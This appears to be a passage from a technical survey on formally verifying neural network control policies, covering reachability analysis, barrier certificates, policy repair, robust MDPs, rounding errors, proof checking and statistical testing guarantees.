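In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish two families of methods. *Propagation* methods pass sets through the network and the environment in turn, as in the table, although usually with more precise shapes than boxes. They can handle more state variables but lose precision. *Combinatorial* methods encode the network and the environment together, for example as a mixed-integer program, which preserves the link between speed and braking. They can also treat several steps as one problem, but this takes much more computation.

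No algorithm can compute exact answers for all such systems. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 proof that reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

Akinwande and colleagues try to reduce the loss of precision with FaBRIC, a method that computes sets of states forward from the start for most of the run and backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the final forward and backward sets don't overlap, and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

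To compute one step backward, FaBRIC solves mixed-integer programs for the smallest and largest value of each state variable among all states that might lead into the target set. These values define a box, which is usually very large. FaBRIC then repeats the calculation within this box, which allows tighter bounds on the network and the environment. In an aircraft model with six state variables, the final box was over 2,900 times smaller than one from an earlier method.

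To prove that a policy reaches its goal, FaBRIC needs the opposite kind of set, one containing only states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. A set that is too large would make the proof unsound, so FaBRIC picks a candidate box, for example by testing sample points, and accepts it only if a forward calculation confirms that all of its states lead to the goal.

These are the results for the largest networks on three benchmarks:

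| Benchmark | Steps forward + backward | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC: reach the goal | FaBRIC: avoid unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Simple car (Unicycle) | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft (Attitude) | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward analysis checks both requirements, so the fair comparison is with the sum of the two FaBRIC times. By this measure, FaBRIC was 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the simple car, but took about eight times as long on the cart and twice as long on the aircraft.

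Network size had surprisingly little effect on the analysis time for the aircraft. Forward analysis of the largest network took only slightly longer than the 6,980 seconds needed for one with a quarter as many neurons. Most of the time seems to have gone into the nonlinear motion in six dimensions, not the ReLUs. The networks learned by imitating a conventional controller, so these results are about neural policies in general, not specifically about reinforcement learning.

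### Certificates

A *certificate* is a function that reduces a claim about whole runs to checks of single steps. A *barrier function* *B* has to meet three conditions:

- *B* is positive in every start state;
- *B* is not positive in any unsafe state;
- if *B* is positive in a state, it is still positive after the policy's next step.

If a run starts with a positive value, the value stays positive and the run never becomes unsafe. A *Lyapunov function* is used similarly to show that runs reach a goal. It is positive everywhere except at the goal and decreases along every run.

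For the following car, *B* = *p* − *v*²/200 works while the gap is shrinking, and *B* = *p* works otherwise. Under full braking, *B* stays constant, so a car that can still stop remains able to stop. The solver has to check whether the policy ever takes *B* from a positive value to zero or below. In the opening example, the policy fails to brake at 21 metres and *B* falls from 3 to −3, at least two steps before the collision. Since the policy acts only every 0.1 seconds, the check must also rule out a collision between two decisions.

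To find a certificate for a complicated system, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as one. A solver searches for states where the certificate's conditions fail, training continues with these states, and the loop repeats until the solver finds no more. If the loop doesn't end, the policy may be unsafe, or the certificate may be a poor one.

The conditions can involve sines, exponentials and derivatives, which linear solvers don't handle. A common choice is dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions over the real numbers. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the formula is proven to have no solution. Its other answer means only that the formula would have a solution if the constraints were loosened by a small chosen amount. As with single decisions, researchers have turned to faster methods based on bounds, such as the one in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier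 Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

The networks are still small. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) tests neural certificates for a pendulum, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and both mixed-integer programming and α,β-CROWN as verifiers. It trains on whole regions where the certificate conditions fail instead of random failing points. With mixed-integer programming, this reduced the average number of training rounds needed for a successful proof from 1,934 to 1,563. The benefit on this task is uncertain because the count for random points varied by about 500 between runs, but the method also needed fewer rounds with the larger network and with α,β-CROWN.

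Alternating between verification and retraining can be slow even when the certificate is known. Kresse and colleagues gave the exact braking condition to a verifier for ReLU networks, which checked a car-following policy with four layers of 64 units. The policy passed after an average of 1,760 seconds of verification and retraining.

### Policies with one action per cell

Another approach is to train policies that are easy to check, whereas the methods so far verify a given network. This approach divides the state space into finitely many boxes, or *cells*, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a cell. A verifier can then look up the action instead of computing bounds on a network, and it only has to over-approximate the environment's motion.

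*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, alternates between training and verification, and divides the cells further when a proof fails. Kresse and colleagues keep the cells fixed. They train their policies by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but the trained policies are digital circuits made of small lookup tables. Each circuit first compares its inputs with a row of thresholds, which form the cell borders.

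To verify such a policy, a program starts with boxes that cover the initial states. At each step, it moves each box forward using the action of its cell, then cuts the result along cell borders. It usually merges boxes that end up in the same cell, which keeps their number manageable but makes them larger.

### Repairing a policy after a failed proof

Retraining a policy that fails verification can introduce new failures elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues instead change the actions of individual cells. Their method, ReachECO, uses the failed proof to find out which cells to change:

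1. **Go forward.** Compute the reachable boxes step by step until one of them may become unsafe.
2. **Try other actions.** Look for actions that keep this box safe for one more step.
3. **Go back.** If there are none, return to the box it came from and look for actions that keep that box safe for two steps. Continue further back if necessary.
4. **Combine.** Collect the safe options for all failing boxes, and use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies them all and stays close to the original policy.
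5. **Recheck.** Continue the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Step 4 is necessary because two boxes in the same cell may need different actions. Synthesis has the same difficulty, because states of the same colour have to share an action. If no combination works, ReachECO looks for a change further back in time.

ReachECO also stores regions in which every available action leads to failure, so it does not need to search ahead again from states in those regions. On the car-following task with gaps of up to 30 metres, this reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact braking condition, it took 3 seconds.

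Any policy that ReachECO returns has passed the reachability check. The method terminates if its search steps do, but it may return "unknown". If it tries every action and some assignment of actions to cells passes the check, it will find one. Trying every action is rarely practical, so the experiments use a short list of candidates. For gaps of up to 100 metres, even a list of 11 accelerations was too long, because ReachECO had to look at least 11 steps ahead. It succeeded when full braking was the only alternative.

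| Benchmark | Policies | Failures before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following (ACC) | 5 | 12% to 33% of sampled runs | – | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking (Docking2D) | 3 | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Driving around obstacles (Car2D) | 1 | none in 1,000 runs | 39 | 42 s |

All nine policies passed after repair. In the car-following task, the proof covers unlimited time, and ReachECO changed the action in about 13% of the state space. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, unsurprisingly, since each collision subtracts 2,000 points. Five attempts to fine-tune a neural policy on the same task, with a reward for keeping its distance, all failed to eliminate collisions.

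Docking is the hardest of the three tasks. The spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the dock, and the proof had to cover more than 850 steps. None of the tools in a 2025 competition could verify the competition's own controller for the full set of start positions. ReachECO covered a larger set, but for policies built to be checked, so the results don't show that it is a better verifier for ordinary networks. These policies divide the four-dimensional state space into about 690 million cells, and the largest repair changed fewer than one in 100,000 of them.

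On Car2D, the failed proof showed a possible collision after three steps, which did not occur in any of the 1,000 sampled runs. Some of the 39 changed cells lie in regions that the sampled runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these possible failures were rare but real, or false alarms from boxes that had grown too large. ReachECO treats both the same way, so some of its changes may be unnecessary.

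The three systems have two to four state variables, and each benchmark needs its own calculation of how boxes move. Kresse and colleagues name systems with more dimensions as the most important open problem.

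## What a proof about a policy guarantees

A solver's verdict is a statement about a formula. To conclude from it that the deployed agent is safe, we need four more premises:

1. The model describes the environment correctly.
2. The solver's arithmetic was accurate enough.
3. The policy in the formula is the one that runs on the machine.
4. The property in the formula is the one that people want.

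### Small errors in the model

Suppose a robot has to take 20 steps in a row without slipping. If it slips on 10% of its steps, it succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, about 0.122. At a slip rate of 12%, the probability is 0.88²⁰, about 0.078. A model checker given the 10% rate will correctly report that the robot has at least a 0.1 probability of success, but the robot will fall short of that threshold on a slightly more slippery floor where the rate is 12%.

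The usual remedy is to make the policy robust. SMPMC could check the policy for slip rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, and a *robust MDP* also covers all the values in between. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, defines a robust MDP as an MDP whose transition probabilities can take any values in an uncertainty set. An imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the values worst for the agent. If the slip rate can lie anywhere between 8% and 12%, nature picks 12%, and the guaranteed value is 0.078.

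The guaranteed value also depends on how freely nature can choose. For example, suppose a robot succeeds only if it doesn't slip on its first step but does slip on its second, and the slip rate *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3. If both steps share the same *p*, the success probability is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is at least 0.09. If nature can choose a separate rate for each state, it picks 0.3 and then 0.1, and the value drops to 0.07. The lower figure is safe to rely on, but it may lead a user to reject a good policy. The guaranteed value also depends on what nature can observe. In one example by Suilen and colleagues, nature can hold the agent's expected reward to 55 if it sees the agent's action before choosing, but only to 75 if it does not.

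The uncertainty set needs evidence. If a robot slipped 100 times in 1,000 test steps, a standard 95% confidence interval for its slip rate runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. This supports the set above only if the test floor resembles the real one. A model with 100 estimated probabilities needs wider intervals, because on average five of 100 such intervals miss the true value. Marzari and colleagues add that real environments change over time, and they consider it an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the closed loop or a set of environments.

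### How exact a computed value is

The proof that SMPMC's conflicts are correct assumes exact values, but all tools in the experiments by Heck and colleagues used a variant of value iteration with a precision of 10⁻⁴. If the best value of an induced MDP is just above the threshold and Storm's approximation is just below it, the theory solver could report a conflict that excludes good policies. An error this small rarely matters in practice, but it can change the verdict if a user sets the threshold at exactly the best achievable value.

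Plain value iteration can be much further off. It stops when its estimates barely change from one round to the next, but the true value may still be arbitrarily far away, as Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Suppose a robot is stuck in mud and has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of getting free and reaching the exit. It will get out eventually, so the true value, its probability of reaching the exit, is 1. After one round, the algorithm's estimate has risen from 0 to 0.000001. If the algorithm is set to stop when changes fall below 10⁻⁴, it stops here and reports 0.000001.

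*Interval iteration* avoids this error by also computing a second sequence of numbers, which starts at 1 and approaches the value from above. It stops only when the two sequences are close. For the robot in the mud, the upper number stays at 1, so the algorithm continues until the lower number is close to 1. Certain loops in the model could keep the upper number too high forever, so the method has to merge them first.

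Kohlen and colleagues implemented interval iteration and proved the program correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers rounding errors, since the program always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The program is competitive in speed with unverified tools. Proofs on paper had not always prevented mistakes in this area. The published pseudocode for a related algorithm contains an omission that affects one of 78 benchmark models.

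### Certificates for policy values

Another way to gain confidence in a model checker is to have it output a *certificate*, which is evidence for its result that a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for the values that SMPMC and PAYNT rely on.

A certificate for an upper bound on the probability of reaching a goal assigns a number to each state, with 1 for the goal. For every other state and each action, the checker averages the next states' numbers, weighted by probability. If this average never exceeds the state's own number, each number is a valid upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal from that state.

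For the robot that always goes forward, for example, the certificate gives 0.8 for the corridor and 0 for the closet. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the corridor and 0 for the closet. Both pass, so the policy's value is at most 0.8, regardless of how the model checker found these numbers.

Lower bounds need more evidence. For the robot that always goes back, a value of 1 in the corridor would pass the reverse test, because the corridor leads only to itself and 1 ≥ 1. The certificate must therefore also include ranks that prove the goal is within reach, much like those Dräger and colleagues used to exclude false solutions.

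Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to Storm and built a checker that uses exact fractions and is proved correct in Isabelle. With a limit of 15 minutes per run, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test problems. Storm usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out above 10 million. Ordinary floating-point rounding made many certificates invalid, and the checker rejected them. The checker also helped the team find bugs in their code. The translation of a written model description into an MDP remains unverified.

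Researchers have extended the idea to other requirements. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers several temporal requirements at once. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that search for a policy and its certificate together. In one example, at least 90% of a robot swarm has to reach a goal, and no more than 10% may be in a narrow passage at any time. The algorithms look only for certificates of a simple linear form, so they can miss policies that need a more complicated one.

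SMPMC doesn't produce certificates, and Chatterjee and colleagues leave the variant of value iteration that SMPMC uses to future work. A user could still certify a "yes" by using a certifying algorithm to recompute the value of the resulting policy in each environment. Certifying a "no" would be much harder, because it would require a certificate for every conflict, of which there may be hundreds of thousands, and a proof that these conflicts together exclude every policy.

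### Rounding in neural networks

Most network verifiers model networks using real-number arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

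Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's real-number output and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

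An attacker has to design such networks deliberately. For an ordinary trained policy, rounding probably matters mainly when two actions have almost equal scores. If a verifier can bound the rounding error on the actual hardware, it could allow for this by requiring the best action's score to lead by more than that bound. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

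Research on verifying the rounded network directly is still at an early stage. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough to verify floating-point networks if the number of exponent bits is fixed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in robustness proofs.

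Rounding affects how researchers score verifiers. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples. With the tolerance, the number of credited "safe" verdicts fell from 1,382 to 1,370 for NeuralSAT and from 1,122 to 740 for SobolBox, but stayed at 1,493 for α,β-CROWN.

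### Proofs for network verdicts

A counterexample is easy to check, but a "safe" verdict needs a longer proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such proofs as trees that copy the verifier's search. Each ReLU split is a branching point, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine that case's linear constraints into a contradiction.

The earlier example with two ReLUs, where the claim was that *z* = *a* − 2*b* is at most 0.6, has a proof tree with two leaves. When the first unit is active, the constraints include *a* = *x*, *b* ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ *x* − 0.5. Adding the two inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives 2*b* ≥ *x* − 0.5. Therefore *z* = *x* − 2*b* is at most 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that *z* > 0.6. When the first unit is inactive, *a* = 0 and *b* ≥ 0, so *z* is at most 0.

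A checker for such proofs only has to multiply, add and compare. Gokavarapu proposes doing this with exact fractions, so that the verdict doesn't depend on a linear-programming solver's tolerance. Marabou can produce such proofs, but their size is a problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

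The checker is much easier to prove correct than the whole verifier, which is a large program optimised for speed (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified proof checker for network verification, and notes that newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees still lack a certified checker.

Combining such a proof with a proof about the rest of the system still involves trusting the network verifier. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects network verifiers to several proof assistants. One of them, Imandra, accepts the verifier's result as an axiom, without proof. Importing the actual proofs is future work.

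*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) goes further for bound propagation. It defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates. The proof does not cover the fast GPU code.

### The verified policy and the deployed one

A proof holds for the exact policy in the formula. Before verification, developers usually export the network from its training software to another format, and George and colleagues describe how this can change what the network computes. Some exporters record only the operations that the network performs in one run, so they can miss a branch that it takes on other inputs. Errors in padding or input preprocessing are harder to notice, because the network still runs and the verifier still returns a verdict.

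Other changes are intentional. Developers often *quantise* a network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, to save memory or time. This can change which of two closely scored actions the policy picks, so a proof about the original network does not cover the quantised one, or vice versa. Retraining also produces a different policy, which needs a new proof.

The same applies to a decision tree extracted from a network. Suppose the tree picks the same action as the network in 99.9% of decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the two differ at least once in about 9.5% of runs with 100 steps. After a disagreement, the network may enter states that the tree never reaches, where a proof about the tree's runs gives no information.

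The simplest solution is to deploy the tree, and another is to prove that the tree and the network always agree. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a box of inputs, so a network verifier could check whether the network ever picks a different action in that box. This takes at least one query per leaf, and exact agreement is unlikely unless the network is trained for it. Kresse and colleagues avoid the gap by verifying and repairing the circuit that would run.

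### The property and its meaning

A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 per run will fail ten times on average over 1,000 independent runs. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 99.996%. To have a 95% chance of 1,000 runs without a failure, the policy needs a failure rate of about 1 in 19,500. The right threshold for a single run therefore depends on how often the agent will run.

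An expected reward can give even less information about individual runs. A policy that always earns 10 has the same expected reward as one that earns 1,000 in 1% of runs and nothing in the others. If the second policy is unacceptable, the formula has to include another requirement that excludes it.

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue that saying a robot behaves "as desired" is ambiguous without a formal model and a specification. Their example is an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, avoid the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. They write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

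Even a specification this short can fail to express what was intended. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that first visits the break room after a million steps satisfies the formula. The printed requirement for the conference room also lacks a pair of brackets. It is meant to say "whenever the room is busy, the robot is not in it", but under the usual rules of precedence it means "if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it at the start". A robot that starts elsewhere and later interrupts every meeting would pass a correct check of the printed formula.

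### What a negative answer means

When a synthesis tool reports that no policy exists, this means no policy of the permitted form, memory and size meets the threshold in the given model. For one refuelling problem, Heck and colleagues proved in 1.2 seconds that no five-node decision tree works, and found a seven-node tree in 1.6 seconds.

A policy may be safe even if a proof of its safety fails. A time-out doesn't show whether the policy is safe, or even that the problem is hard, because another solver may solve it quickly.

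### Guarantees from test runs

Test runs can support a guarantee without a formal model. If a policy fails in 1% of runs, the probability that it completes 299 independent runs without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, about 4.95%, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. If we observe 299 such runs without a failure, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. 298 runs would not be enough, because that probability would be slightly above 5%.

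This guarantee avoids several of the problems above. The tester runs the deployed code on the deployed hardware, so the test covers rounding and export errors. The policy can have any architecture, and the tester doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. But the runs have to be independent and resemble real use, and someone still has to define what counts as a failure.

The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance and count every failure. If one run fails, the same conclusion requires 473 runs in total. Testing several policies and reporting only one that passes is misleading. If a team tests 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure is about 64%.

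A proof can rule out failures for every input in a region, including inputs that an attacker chooses. Test runs measure only how often the policy fails under the test conditions. The number of failure-free runs needed to support a claimed failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate, so a claim of less than one failure in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

Tests and proofs can support each other. Tests can supply the probability intervals for a robust MDP, and a solver can then compute a guaranteed value for it. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence if all the intervals are valid together at that level.

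### Policies with memory, other agents or attention

One-step checks suit a policy whose output depends only on the current observation. A recurrent network has a *hidden state* *h*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as memory. Its output depends on both *h* and the current observation.

Marzari and colleagues therefore ask whether any hidden state that a real history can produce leads to a forbidden output. These hidden states are hard to find. Giving each number in *h* its own range usually includes many combinations that never occur, which causes false alarms. Unrolling the network for ten steps covers only histories of that length.

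Some researchers turn a recurrent network into a finite-state controller by dividing its hidden states into groups. A model checker can then verify the controller, but the proof applies to the original network only if the grouping preserves its behaviour. The number of groups can also grow very quickly. Dividing each of 64 hidden values into three ranges gives 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) combinations.

With several agents, it may be impossible to say which decision is wrong. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each enters because it sees the doorway is clear. Either decision would be safe if the other robot waited, but together they cause a collision. Under Marzari and colleagues' definition for cooperating agents, a violation occurs when at least one agent makes a forbidden decision. This allows each agent to be checked separately, but in the doorway example the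 definition either misses the collision or forbids a robot from entering even when the other one waits.

Marzari and colleagues do not settle when checking each agent separately is enough. Checking all agents together avoids the problem but soon becomes too large. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions at every step.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because they use *attention*, which weights each part of the input by multiplying computed quantities together and passing the results through an exponential function. Fixing whether each ReLU is active therefore no longer makes the network linear, so the basic method of Reluplex and Marabou does not apply directly. Bound propagation can still handle attention, and the library behind α,β-CROWN supports it, but the bounds may be too loose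 to prove a claim.

The other difficulty is the input. A transformer policy can read a history of varying length, whereas the usual one-step query has a fixed number of inputs, each with its own range. A check for histories of 50 steps does not cover histories of 51. Even at a fixed length, most combinations of observations and actions within those ranges cannot occur in a real run, because each observation depends on the policy's earlier actions.
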